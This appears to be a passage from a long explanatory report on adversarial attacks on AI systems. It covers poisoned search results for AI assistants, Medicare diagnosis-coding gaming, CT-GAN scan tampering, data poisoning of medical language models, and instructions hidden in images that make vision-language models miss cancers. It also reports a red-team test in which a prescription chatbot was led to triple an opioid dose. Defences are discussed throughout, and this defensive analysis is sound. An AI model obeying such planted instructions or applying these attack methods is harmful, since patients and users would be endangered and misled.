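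Microsoft says it has added protections to Copilot and could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It does not say how many still worked, and results differed between assistants. The GhostWriter demonstration came five months later, so attackers could still plant memories in at least some systems.

### Checking what pages claim

Keeping retrieved text separate from commands helps against hidden instructions, which spammers also use against mail filters. It does little against false statements, because the assistant is supposed to use the content of the pages it retrieves. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the difference is. In a laboratory demonstration with 13 models, the researchers planted recommendations in search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology.

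| What the researchers planted | Answers that recommended the target |
|---|---|
| Hidden instructions to the assistant | 0.3% |
| Hidden statements presented as fact | 2.4% |
| One page posing as an official source | 14.2% |
| Three pages that seemed to agree independently | 24.8% |
| An official-looking page, a review citing it, and a forum post citing both | 37.2% |

An attacker can get around a requirement that several sources agree by planting several pages. On Gemini 3 Flash, the model that Chen and colleagues found easiest to fool, one planted page succeeded in 39% of cases, two different pages in 55% and three in 77%. Extra copies of the same page did not raise the success rate. An assistant therefore has to check whether pages have separate origins, for instance by comparing their owners, publication dates and wording. These checks take extra time and computing for every question,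 while software like that in the CCTV test creates new fake reviewers at almost no expense.

Requiring several pages to name a brand also removes good recommendations. Luo and Chen tried a filter that allowed a brand only if at least four of the ten retrieved pages named it. The filter caught the invented brand in 90% of cases but discarded 63% of the legitimate recommendations. It would exclude a small restaurant with only two honest reviews, while an attacker could get past it by getting a fourth page into the results. Moving pages from edited publications ahead of forums and blogs discarded no recommendations, but it only reduced the attack's success rate from 50% to 42% of answers.

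Telling the model to be suspicious gave contradictory results. In Luo and Chen's test, such an instruction raised the average success rate of the attack by 10.5 percentage points. A longer instruction lowered the success rate by 7 to 11 points on the three models that Chen and colleagues tried. Part of the difference may be that Chen and colleagues' models could run further searches, whereas Luo and Chen's had to answer from ten fixed pages. Suspicion can also lead a model to reject genuine products. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the table, but in a separate test without any attack it rejected OpenClaw, a genuine AI assistant, or its add-ons in 8 of 10 cases.

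The same model recommended Luo and Chen's invented brands half the time. They asked about everyday purchases, mostly in Chinese, and changed only a name in otherwise genuine pages. A provider that tests its assistant against crude fakes may therefore wrongly conclude that it is safe. Before an expensive purchase, a buyer can open the cited pages and look for the product at a shop unconnected to them. This would have exposed the Apollo 9 in a few minutes, though checking takes up much of the time the assistant was meant to save.

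## Have models that read medical records been manipulated?

Some of the models that determine health insurers' income use records that the insurers themselves submit. Insurers can therefore influence these models more easily than a hotel company can influence an AI assistant's recommendations, because the company must first get its text in front of the assistant.

Someone might misuse a medical record to get a larger payment, change a patient's treatment, or steal the patient's data. Stealing data doesn't require a model to make a mistake, so this section covers only payment and treatment. The evidence on payment comes from a system in use that handles hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the evidence on treatment from a laboratory demonstration.

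### How a diagnosis becomes a payment

Medicare is the US public health insurance for older people and some disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for the services they provide. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed amount for each member, and the insurer covers the member's care. About 35 million people, 55% of those eligible, were in Medicare Advantage in 2025, according to *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) by the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress.

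If the amount were the same for everyone, insurers would do best by avoiding sick people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, therefore uses a model to predict what each member will cost. The model is a linear regression, which assigns a fixed value to each characteristic of a person and adds the values up. CMS fitted it to the records of people in traditional Medicare, using their diagnoses from 2018 to predict their costs in 2019. The result is a risk score:

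raw score = value for age and sex + values for diagnosed conditions + values for certain combinations of conditions.

A person with average costs has a score of 1. CMS makes two further adjustments, set out for 2027 in CMS's *Announcement of Calendar Year (CY) 2027 Medicare Advantage (MA) Capitation Rates* (2026). It divides the score by 1.079, because scores in traditional Medicare have risen since the model was built. It then takes off 5.9%, because Medicare Advantage insurers record more diagnoses than doctors in traditional Medicare do. The payment is therefore roughly

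payment = base rate × (raw score / 1.079) × (1 − 0.059).

The base rate depends on the county and the insurer's bid. Suppose it is $12,000 a year, and a member is a 77-year-old woman who lives at home and does not receive Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. The values below come from CMS's *2024 Rate Announcement* (2023), which introduced the model that CMS will still use in 2027.

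| | Diabetes recorded | Diabetes and heart failure recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 75–79 | 0.465 | 0.465 |
| Diabetes | 0.166 | 0.166 |
| Heart failure | – | 0.360 |
| Diabetes together with heart failure | – | 0.112 |
| Raw score | 0.631 | 1.103 |
| Score after both adjustments | 0.550 | 0.962 |
| Payment for the year | $6,604 | $11,543 |

One more diagnosis raises the payment by about $4,940, or 75%. The insurer receives this money no matter how much it later spends on treating her heart. This increase is on the high side because the payment includes an extra amount when these two conditions occur together. MedPAC puts the average increase for the 20 most common conditions at about $3,400 a year.

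An insurer that reports heart failure in a healthy woman is carrying out an evasion attack. It can't poison the model, because CMS trains it only on data from traditional Medicare. But it has little need to, because it supplies the model's input and a published table lists what every code is worth. Keeping the table secret would achieve little. The model adds up fixed values, so an insurer could work out what a condition is worth by comparing its payments for two members who differ only in that condition.

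### How true diagnoses can lead to overpayment

Insurers reply that a longer list of diagnoses may just be more complete, and MedPAC accepts that this is part of the explanation. Traditional Medicare mostly pays doctors by procedure, so they have little financial reason to record every condition a patient has. A fuller record can also help the patient. For example, a doctor who sees in the record that a patient has weak kidneys can avoid prescribing a drug that could damage them.

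But even truthful coding can make the payments too high, because the model was trained on incomplete records. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a condition that adds $5,000 a year to their costs, an average of $1,000 per person across the whole group. In the training data, doctors recorded it for only 100 of them. The other 100 are counted among the 900 people without the code, and raise that group's average cost by 100 × $5,000 / 900, or $556. The regression therefore assigns $556 to everybody and a further $4,444 to those with the code.

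An insurer now enrols 1,000 similar people and correctly records the condition in all 200. The model adds an average of

$556 + 0.2 × $4,444 = $1,444

per person, although the condition still costs only $1,000 per person. The insurer has told no lies and receives $444 too much for each member. So when risk scores are higher in Medicare Advantage, this can show that the government is overpaying without showing that anybody committed fraud.

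Retraining the model on the insurers' own, more complete records would correct the error in this example, and some commenters on CMS's plans for 2027 proposed something similar. But insurers would then supply the model's training data as well as its inputs. MedPAC also finds that the records insurers submit about members' care are incomplete.

### How much higher are the scores?

In a 2020 study, Geruso and Layton measured the effect by using county-level data to see how scores changed when people moved into Medicare Advantage. According to MedPAC's summary, scores rose about 6% faster than in traditional Medicare in the first year after enrolment and about 2% faster in the second. Changing insurer is unlikely to make people's health worsen that abruptly.

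MedPAC compares people who match on age, sex, whether they receive Medicaid and whether they live in an institution. It assumes that such groups are equally healthy on average and attributes any remaining difference in scores to coding. By this method, scores in Medicare Advantage were about 14% higher in 2024, and MedPAC projects 10% for 2026. After the 5.9% reduction, about 4% remains, which is worth $22 billion, or roughly $600 per member.

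The insurers' side disputes these figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for Medicare Advantage, cites an analysis by CMS leaders that puts the difference at only 1.5–2%, well below MedPAC's estimate both before and after the reduction. Becker's *Medicare Advantage spending 14% higher than fee for service* quotes an industry statement that MedPAC's estimates "do not accurately reflect Medicare Advantage spending". USC Schaeffer Center's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* describes the criticism as an advocacy campaign to discredit the commission. But CMS is more than just another interested party, and its official position for 2027 is that the 5.9% reduction is sufficient.

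MedPAC's assumption of equal health may be wrong, and its estimate would be too high if people in Medicare Advantage were sicker than others of the same age and sex. But other methods have produced similar or larger estimates. One study that MedPAC cites followed people who switched into Medicare Advantage and estimated the difference at 18.6% in 2021, before CMS began to phase in the current model.

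A 2025 study by Oseran and colleagues, also cited by MedPAC, provides a more direct check using laboratory tests and medical records. It found that obesity and chronic kidney disease were no more common in Medicare Advantage than in traditional Medicare. In the data that determine payments, however, insurers reported obesity 96% more often and moderate kidney disease 56% more often. Under-recording in traditional Medicare could explain much of this gap, but the findings contradict the idea that Medicare Advantage members are simply sicker.

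None of these figures measures how many codes are false. MedPAC lists both fraudulent submissions and more thorough documentation among the causes, and says that the available data are often not enough to separate the causes. Knowingly reporting a disease that a patient does not have would be a malicious incident, but recording a real one would not, even when it makes the payment too high. The $22 billion is therefore an estimate of overpayment and does not prove wrongdoing by any particular insurer.

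### Making extra codes less profitable

CMS can leave the diagnoses that are easiest to inflate out of the model. McDermott Will & Emery's *CMS Finalizes Risk Adjustment Model in 2024 Rate Announcement* explains that CMS's design rules call for excluding categories that are especially open to discretionary coding. CMS removed angina, a type of chest pain, which the insurers that coded most heavily had reported 2.5 times as often as doctors in traditional Medicare.

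Another option is to keep a condition in the payment model but stop paying more for its severe forms. Insurers tended to report diabetes with complications far more often than traditional Medicare did, and diabetes without complications less often. CMS gave all the forms the same value, 0.166 in the example above. An insurer no longer gains by reporting the more severe code, but one whose diabetic members really have serious complications is underpaid.

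MedPAC estimates that the new model reduced the difference in scores by 2.9 percentage points in each year from 2024 to 2026, while CMS phased it in. This is the largest improvement so far, and it did not require investigating individual records.

CMS could also increase the 5.9% reduction, which it has had the legal authority to do for years but has never done. MedPAC calculates that 9.3% would have cancelled the average difference in 2026. The change would be easy to make, but the same reduction would apply to every insurer, however inflated its scores are. Suppose one insurer's scores are 3% too high and another's 25%. After a 5.9% reduction, the first is underpaid by 3% and the second is still overpaid by 18%. After a 9.3% reduction, the first is underpaid by 7% and the second is still overpaid by 13%.

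This is a difficulty because insurers' coding varies a great deal. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding was smaller than the existing reduction, while eight insurers had scores more than 20% above those in traditional Medicare. A larger reduction for the insurers that code most heavily would be fairer, but CMS would have to estimate each insurer's coding separately, and a small insurer whose members really are unusually sick could lose money it needs for their care.

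### Linking a code to a visit and to a test

Medicare requires a diagnosis to come from a face-to-face visit, which may be by video. But insurers also search old medical files for unreported conditions and submit them as "chart reviews". Until now, they could do this without naming the visit at which the doctor made the diagnosis.

Insurers submitted 88.8 million of these unlinked records in 2023. CMS tried to match each one to a reported visit by the same patient to the same provider, allowing a difference of three days. It found no match for about 85% of them. CMS believes that a significant majority of the unlinked records should have been reported as visits or could be linked to visits already reported, so the figure doesn't mean that 85% of the diagnoses were invented. But neither CMS nor an auditor could tell which service had led to a given diagnosis.

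From 2027, CMS will ignore diagnoses from unlinked chart reviews, except for members who have switched Medicare Advantage insurers. Most commenters opposed a ban without exceptions. They argued that some valid diagnoses could not be linked for technical reasons and that small insurers would suffer most. CMS replied that insurers must report every service anyway, even one that produces no bill.

CMS's *2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rate Announcement* (2026) estimates that the rule will lower payments by 1.53%. It also projects that the underlying trend in coding will raise risk scores by 2.5% in the same year, which would more than cancel the saving. One commenter pointed out that insurers could recover some of the lost diagnoses by linking them to visits. If the links are genuine, the rule will have worked as intended. But a link proves only that the patient saw a doctor, and a patient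 who went in for a sore knee may still be given a false diagnosis of heart failure.

A test result is stronger evidence. Stage 3 kidney disease adds 0.127 to the raw score and stage 4 adds 0.514, a difference of about $4,050 a year with the base rate used above. Doctors tell the stages apart largely by a blood test, so CMS could require the result before paying for the higher stage. It would have to collect and check millions of results, and patients who had not been tested recently would need another appointment. The method also does not work for conditions that no blood test can confirm, such as moderate or severe depression, which adds 0.299.

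### Auditing a random sample

An auditor can compare a reported diagnosis with the patient's medical file, but checking every diagnosis would be far too expensive. In *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris recommend carefully checking a random sample, because this limits how common undetected attacks can be. If 1% of diagnoses were unsupported, a random sample of 300 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time, so if an auditor finds support for all 300, the true share is very likely below 1%.

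How well audits deter false codes depends on how much the insurer must repay when auditors find one. Suppose auditors check one code in 100 and the insurer repays only the money for each false code they find. On average, the insurer then repays $49 for a false code worth $4,940. The government can increase the repayment by applying the error rate in the sample to all similar payments. If 20 of 200 sampled codes are unsupported, the insurer repays 10% of all those payments.

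Applying the rate more widely can be unfair to an honest insurer with an unlucky sample. With 20 errors in 200, the true rate could plausibly be from about 6% to 14%. Reclaiming money at only the lower rate would protect the insurer from repaying too much but leave some of the overpayment unrecovered. A larger sample would narrow the range but take more of the auditors' time.

CMS already audits insurers' diagnoses, and one commenter suggested starting with the insurers whose coding is most unusual. This would probably find more errors per audit. CMS would still need a random sample to estimate how common errors are overall and to catch insurers that cheat without standing out.

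An audit of this kind also depends on the medical file being accurate. If a doctor has written "heart failure" in the file without good reason, the code will still match the file. The auditor then needs other evidence, such as a heart scan, a prescription or a second doctor's opinion.

### Separating the person who profits from the person who diagnoses

The incentive to exaggerate is strongest when the company that receives the payment also looks for the diagnoses. Insurers look for them through chart reviews and health risk assessments, in which someone questions and examines a member, often at home. In 2016 MedPAC recommended that CMS stop counting diagnoses that came only from these assessments. It also recommended using two years of diagnoses instead of one, so that a chronic condition would still count if a doctor failed to record it in one of those years.

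Both measures were therefore known a decade ago. Excluding the assessments would remove a source of codes that doctors in traditional Medicare hardly ever use. Insurers could still send someone to visit a frail member. Any serious condition the visitor found should lead to treatment, which would produce a diagnosis that counts. People who have trouble getting to a doctor are most at risk of being overlooked. MedPAC's later work suggests excluding chart reviews too, which would go further than CMS's rule for 2027.

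Separation is harder when insurers pass part of their fixed payment to groups of doctors, because the doctors who make the diagnoses then earn more when their patients look sicker in the records. MedPAC lists these arrangements among the reasons for heavier coding. Banning them would remove that motive, but it would also remove the doctors' reason to avoid unnecessary treatment, which is one of the main arguments for paying a fixed amount.

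### Altering a record to change a prediction

Hospitals can also use models to predict which patients are likely to deteriorate or die. Someone who altered the record of a patient in danger could make that patient look safe, and staff might then give the patient less attention or the wrong treatment.

*Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks on Deep* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2018) showed how an algorithm can find such alterations. In a laboratory demonstration, the researchers trained a neural network on MIMIC-III, a research collection of real intensive-care records, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Each record was a table with a row for each type of measurement and a column for each point in time. The researchers had full access to the network's internals.

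The network calculates one number for survival and one for death, and predicts whichever outcome has the higher number. To turn a prediction of death into one of survival, the algorithm looks for an altered record that makes the following total as small as possible:

(number for death − number for survival) + λ × (sum of all changes to the record).

The first part has no further effect once the two numbers are equal, so pushing the prediction further brings no benefit. The second part penalizes changes to the input, and the researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty. Like other programs that build adversarial examples, the algorithm adjusts the input in small steps until the prediction flips, but at each step it also cancels any change too small to justify its penalty.

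Suppose the number for death is 0.5 higher than the number for survival. Lowering the latest value of a blood test by one unit narrows the gap by 0.25, while the same change to a value from three days earlier narrows it by only 0.05. The algorithm would lower the latest value by two units and leave the older one alone, since the older one would have to change by ten units.

Sun and colleagues wanted to change only a few entries because many tiny changes to a medical record could add signs of diseases the patient never had. In an image, many tiny changes might be harder to notice. They found that a small change to a record could lead a well-trained network to classify a dying patient as healthy, especially when the patient was already close to the dividing line between the two predictions.

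To help guard against manipulation, the researchers combined the results into a score showing which measurements most influence a prediction, so that staff could take extra care with them. A hospital could use such a score to decide when to repeat a blood test, which would also catch ordinary typing errors.

### Could someone do this in a hospital?

An outside attacker would have to obtain the model, break into the record system, and change the right values after they were measured and before the model used them. A new blood test an hour later could undo the effect. Nurses and doctors also see the patient, and they may not trust a reassuring prediction about someone who is struggling to breathe.

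An employee with permission to edit records would face fewer obstacles but would have little reason to use an algorithm, because they could delete an allergy or change a dose directly. Raff and colleagues make the same point about medical images, arguing that altering a scan to fool a model takes considerably more effort than changing the patient's record to get the same result. They consider attacks that require full knowledge of a model impractical in most settings.

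The risk would be greater if a hospital acted on a model's output automatically, for instance by sending home patients the model rated low-risk without asking a doctor. Requiring a doctor to confirm each decision would remove most of the danger, but it would also take up some of the time the model was supposed to save.

### Signed entries and reviewed alerts

A hospital can detect later tampering with laboratory results by having the laboratory's computer sign each one. A digital signature is a string of characters calculated from the data and a secret key. If anyone changes a potassium value from 6.1 to 4.1, the signature no longer matches, and the system can refuse to pass the value to the model. Raff and colleagues propose signatures to protect training data, but the method works equally well for the records a model reads in use.

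Staff need to correct genuine mistakes, so the system should keep the old entry and add a new signed one with the person's name and the time. The log shows who made each change, which may discourage an employee from tampering, but it helps the patient only if somebody notices the change in time. Hospitals would have to manage keys for many devices, some of them too old to sign anything. Signatures also don't stop an authorised doctor from entering a false diagnosis, so they would hardly affect the payment problem.

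Even a record with no false entries can lead to the wrong treatment if someone has tampered with the software that interprets it. Many record systems show doctors alerts, such as a suggestion to consider a certain drug. Suppose the drug's manufacturer pays the software company to make the alert appear at a pain score of 4 out of 10 instead of 7. This would influence the treatment of every patient in that range without changing their records. The alert is a fixed rule, but a company could also bias a learned model by choosing which outcomes it is trained to predict.

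Signatures and logs on patients' records would not reveal this, because the change is in the software. A hospital could have doctors and pharmacists with no financial interest in the product review each alert before it goes live and after every update. They can read a simple rule in minutes and compare it with medical guidelines. To check a learned model, they would have to run test cases through it and look for recommendations that the guidelines do not support. Reviews take specialists' time and can delay a useful safety warning, so a hospital might first review alerts that promote a product someone is paid to sell.

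## Can medical scans and clinical language models be attacked?

An insurer that doubts a diagnosis can ask for a scan or photograph as proof. If a model judges the image, a doctor who wants the payment has a reason to alter it. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) argued on these grounds that medicine is especially exposed to adversarial examples. A version of the argument appeared in *Science* the following year.

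### Altering an image to get paid

In one of their examples, a dermatologist earns a fee for each procedure, and an insurer pays for removing a mole only if a model confirms from a photograph that surgery is necessary. The dermatologist can add faint noise to the photograph so that the model always confirms this. A real dermatologist in Florida received 22 years in prison for the underlying fraud, after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

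If a regulator let a model decide whether tumours had shrunk in a trial, a drug company might alter chest scans to get its drug approved. By one estimate, the median cancer drug earns $1.67 billion within four years of approval. An insurer might add noise to pictures of mildly diseased eyes, so that fewer patients qualify for surgery it has to cover.

An insurer could catch a dermatologist who sent in a picture of somebody else's melanoma. Skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones and with everything already submitted. Adding faint noise to the patient's own image is more complicated, but it leaves the distinctive features intact, so the image still matches the earlier ones. If the dermatologist adds noise only to images of borderline moles, a human reviewer may not object either,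 because specialists often disagree about such moles.

In a laboratory demonstration, Finlayson and colleagues trained three neural networks to detect diabetic eye disease, collapsed lungs and melanoma. To alter an image, a program works out for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would increase the model's error, and then computes

next image = limit(current image + step × direction of greater error).

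The "limit" keeps every pixel within 0.02 of its original value, on the scale the model uses. After 20 rounds the picture still looks the same to a person.

| Share of images the model judged correctly | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Noise computed on the model itself | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Noise computed on a substitute | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
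| Visible patch computed on a substitute | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Visible patch cut from a real image | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The substitute was a separately trained network of the same design. A real fraudster would have to guess the design, but Finlayson and colleagues point out that most successful medical image models start from the same few public networks.

### Would it be easier to change the record?

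Raff and colleagues object to this argument, saying that changing the patient's record is easier than altering a scan. Their objection is convincing for an intruder who wants a patient to get the wrong treatment, since the intruder has to break in to change either one.

The objection assumes that the record alone decides what happens next, which isn't true in the dermatologist's case. The dermatologist already writes the record, and the insurer asks for a photograph because it doesn't trust the record. The dermatologist also doesn't have to break into anything.

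Finlayson and colleagues' argument depends on a different assumption, that insurers and regulators will treat a model's reading as final. They offered this as a prediction in 2018. Their argument also assumes that adding noise to an image is the easiest way to commit fraud, but a dermatologist might do as well by photographing an uglier mole on the same patient. Imperfect knowledge of the model is less of an obstacle. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers without full knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, but that rate could still be profitable if a rejected claim has no consequences.

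Raff and colleagues add that attacks on hospitals are mainly ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Their sources date from 2016 and 2018, but *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026) also describes ransomware as a threat to healthcare that escalated between 2010 and 2024. This is good evidence of what outside criminals prefer, but it is little evidence about doctors who overcharge, because they would submit altered images with ordinary claims.

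### Adding and removing tumours

When faint noise misleads a model, a doctor who reads the scan can still overrule it, because the scan looks unchanged. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) took away this protection by adding fake lung tumours to CT scans and erasing real ones, which changed what the doctor saw.

A CT scanner sends its images over the hospital's network to a central server, where radiologists open them. With the hospital's permission, researchers ran a live test of whether an intruder could get between the scanner and the server. They waited at night until the cleaners opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, between the scanner's workstation and the network. They hid the device under a floor panel and could reach it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

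They then scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the result. The scan crossed the network twice, once unencrypted and once over a connection that should have been encrypted but carried the images in readable form. Within ten minutes, the device had also captured the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members.

The researchers altered patients' scans only in a laboratory demonstration, using public data. A lung scan can contain 157 million points, too many for an image-generating network to process at once, so their program works on a small cube around the chosen spot. It blanks out the centre of the cube, and a neural network fills the gap to match the surrounding tissue. During training, a second network classifies cubes as real or filled, and the first learns to produce cubes that the second classifies as real.

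The researchers trained the network that adds tumours on 169 real growths, 10 to 16 millimetres across, which they rotated, flipped and shifted to make 11,323 examples. They trained a second network, which removes tumours, on harmless growths under 3 millimetres. Finally, the program adds noise similar to the noise in the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. Malware could do all this automatically between the scan and the diagnosis.

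Pasting in a ready-made tumour worked badly. One radiologist spotted all ten fakes made this way, but also rejected three of ten real tumours.

Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 scans without knowing the purpose of the study. The researchers had added tumours to 30 of the scans, removed tumours from another 30 and left 20 unaltered. They then explained the attack and gave each radiologist 20 more scans, ten of them altered.

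| Radiologists' errors | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed an added tumour as cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Declared a patient healthy after tumours were removed | 94% | 87% |

The paper's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its detailed counts give 90% rather than 94%, and its results section gives 70% and 90% after the warning, apparently because it averages in an AI model as a fourth reader. The model, which had won a $1 million competition for diagnosing lung cancer, misclassified every added tumour as real. The figures after the warning are also rough, because each is based on only 15 readings.

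Removing a tumour from a scan is more dangerous than adding one, because the patient goes home and nobody orders another test. The radiologists thought a third of the added tumours needed an immediate biopsy or operation, which would frighten and perhaps injure the patient, but a biopsy should find no cancer. The warning hardly helped the radiologists with removed tumours.

### Signing and encrypting scans

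A scanner can sign each scan digitally, so the radiologist's software can refuse to open an altered one. The hidden computer did not have the scanner's secret key, so it could not have signed an altered version.

Encryption would have stopped the attack earlier, because the intruder's device could not have read or usefully changed the data it received. The central server would also have needed a certificate to prove its identity, or the device could have posed as the server. Encryption protects a scan only in transit, whereas a signature also exposes changes made later in storage.

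Neither measure helps if malware alters the scan before the scanner signs it, or inside the radiologist's viewing program after the check. Finlayson and colleagues point out that an eye doctor could also stick a patch on the camera's lens, and the camera would then sign a picture that already contained it. A person looking at the picture would see the patch, so checking a random sample of images by eye could catch this with little extra work.

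Both measures were available in 2019. DICOM, the standard file format for medical images, supported signatures, and some suppliers offered them, but Mirsky and colleagues had never seen them in use. A supplier with over 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not encrypt this traffic because "it is not common practice".

A hospital with recent equipment could therefore have blocked the attack mainly by changing settings and managing certificates. One with older scanners might have had to replace them, since some could not encrypt at all. A hospital that signs its scans also needs a procedure for those that fail the signature check, because repeating a CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation. Practice may have improved since 2019, though hospitals change their systems slowly. In 2013, for example, most American hospitals still used diagnosis codes published in 1978.

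### False medical text in training data

Attackers can also try to corrupt a medical model by publishing false text that its developer may collect for training. Alber, Yang, Alyakin and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, using The Pile, a widely used collection of training text.

According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 0.001% of the text, with false claims about vaccines. This led to 4.8% more harmful content. The false claims took up about 2,000 articles of some 500 tokens each, and the researchers had generated 150,000 articles with AI in a single day.

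NYU Langone, the hospital where some of the researchers work, reports that common tests of medical knowledge did not reveal the poisoning. The damage may have been too narrow to change an average score, as with Kaspersky's poisoned spam filter.

The researchers' remedy is to check a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database of established links between drugs, diseases and other medical concepts. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) gives the results: the check caught 91.9% of harmful content, with an F1 score of 85.7%. This score combines the share of harmful content caught (*r*) with the share of warnings that are correct (*p*):

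F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

With recall *r* at 0.919, precision *p* is about 0.80, so about one warning in five is false. Someone has to review the warnings and keep the database current, because the check will flag new treatments as errors if the database doesn't include them.

A developer can make such poisoning much harder by taking medical text only from vetted sources, though the collection will be narrower. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, a review from August 2026, says that for tools that look up documents while in use, instructions hidden in those documents are often a more pressing danger than poisoning.

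### Instructions hidden in medical images

Some language models also accept images and can read any writing in them. In a laboratory demonstration described in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) gave four such models images of 18 confirmed cancers, including liver scans, photographs of melanomas and microscope slides. In 594 attacks, they added an instruction to report that the organ looked healthy, placing it in the accompanying text, in the image itself, or in another image shown just before.

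| Share of cancers missed | No attack | With a planted instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

On GPT-4o and Reka Core, tiny or faint writing that a person would easily overlook did about as much harm as large print. Faint writing was much less effective on the two Claude models. All four models missed many obvious cancers even without an attack, so a hospital should not have relied on them. Every image showed a cancer, so the study could not measure false alarms.

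Zhang and colleagues tested the same idea on 100 clips of surgical video, using somewhat newer models. When a false message stayed on screen throughout the clip, the share of correct answers fell from 80% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant model, and from 70% to 16% for Qwen 2.5-VL. A message in a single early frame lowered Gemini's score only to 71%. The researchers could make models overlook bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Developers have since replaced most of the models in both studies, so these rates are a poor guide to products on sale in late 2026.

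Clusmann and colleagues told the models to behave ethically, which reduced the attack's success against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8% but did not protect the other models. Adding a second model as a supervisor did not protect them either. It is safer to keep text in the images from reaching the model. A digital signature from the scanner would expose text that someone added later, but patients often bring images on disc from other clinics, and the hospital may not have the keys to check those clinics' signatures.

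Software could find and blank out any writing in an image before the model processes it, but this would also remove useful labels, such as the mark that distinguishes left from right. A specialised network that only estimates the chance of a tumour can't follow written instructions, but faint noise added to the image can still make its estimate wrong. A hospital would also need a separate network for each task.

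### Would a doctor notice?

Clusmann and colleagues recommend that doctors check critical decisions. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, tested how well doctors resist a model instructed to mislead them. 225 doctors made decisions about anonymised intensive-care cases with a model's help. They did not know that the researchers had told the model to steer them towards correct options in some cases and harmful ones in others.

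The doctors made harmful choices 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% with the hostile one. Experience did not clearly protect them. Of the 190 doctors who made at least one harmful decision with the hostile version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

A model's arguments over a whole conversation are more persuasive than a scan wrongly labelled healthy, so doctors might be better at resisting attacks that use hidden writing. They would be less easily misled if they recorded their own reading of the scan before seeing the model's, though this takes extra time.

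### A live test on a prescription chatbot

On 6 January 2026 Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the United States in which an AI system takes part in decisions to renew prescriptions (Utah Department of Commerce, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, 2026). Doctronic's system can renew 192 drugs for chronic conditions. Doctors review its output for the first 250 patients, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026).

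That same month the security firm Mindgard ran a live test on Doctronic's chatbot. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) reports that the chatbot accepted an invented regulatory bulletin as real when Mindgard's researchers showed it one. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), they also got it to triple a dose of the opioid OxyContin and to recommend methamphetamine as a treatment. Mindgard alerted the company in January and said in March that the flaws persisted.

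A patient who wants more opioids has a strong motive to manipulate the model and controls everything typed into the chat. Manipulation can work on other models too. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated 216 conversations and got commercial models to give unsafe advice in 94.4% of trials. Some of the advice concerned drugs as dangerous in pregnancy as thalidomide.

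Even if a patient persuades a chatbot to state a higher dose, a fixed rule outside the model can allow only the drug and dose on the existing prescription. Patients who need a different dose would have to see a doctor, which is a small burden, since the service exists to renew prescriptions. The system must take the existing prescription from a pharmacy or clinic, because a patient could invent one. In May 2026, while the pilot was still running, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require access to patients' health records. Such access would make false claims easier to catch, but requiring it could exclude people who have no regular doctor.

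No malicious incident involving a medical AI product in use appears to have been publicly confirmed. Raff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that health institutions did not yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks on their models, which fits their view that ransomware pays attackers better. But victims might not recognise such an attack. A tumour removed from a scan would look like an ordinary missed diagnosis, and a hospital that does not sign its scans may be unable to tell the difference afterwards. A patient who got a chatbot to raise their dose would have no reason to report it.

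## How have face recognition checks been defeated?

Unlike medical models, face recognition has been the target of confirmed malicious attacks. Criminals have been getting past it since at least 2018, and some have gone to prison. Most used bought photos, forged documents, face-swapping software or a wig. None of the cases below involved an adversarial example.

### How a remote face check works

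A bank that opens accounts online must check that the applicant is the person named on the passport, usually by requesting a picture of the document and a selfie or short video. Chen, Ma and Ma (2019), in *Biometric Authentication Under Threat*, divide such a check into collecting the image, preprocessing it, testing for liveness and matching the face. The liveness test checks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. After matching the face, the system accepts the applicant, rejects them or refers the case to an employee.

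For the matching, a neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and two pictures of the same person should produce similar lists. If *a* is the list for the selfie and *b* the list for the photo on the document, a common measure is

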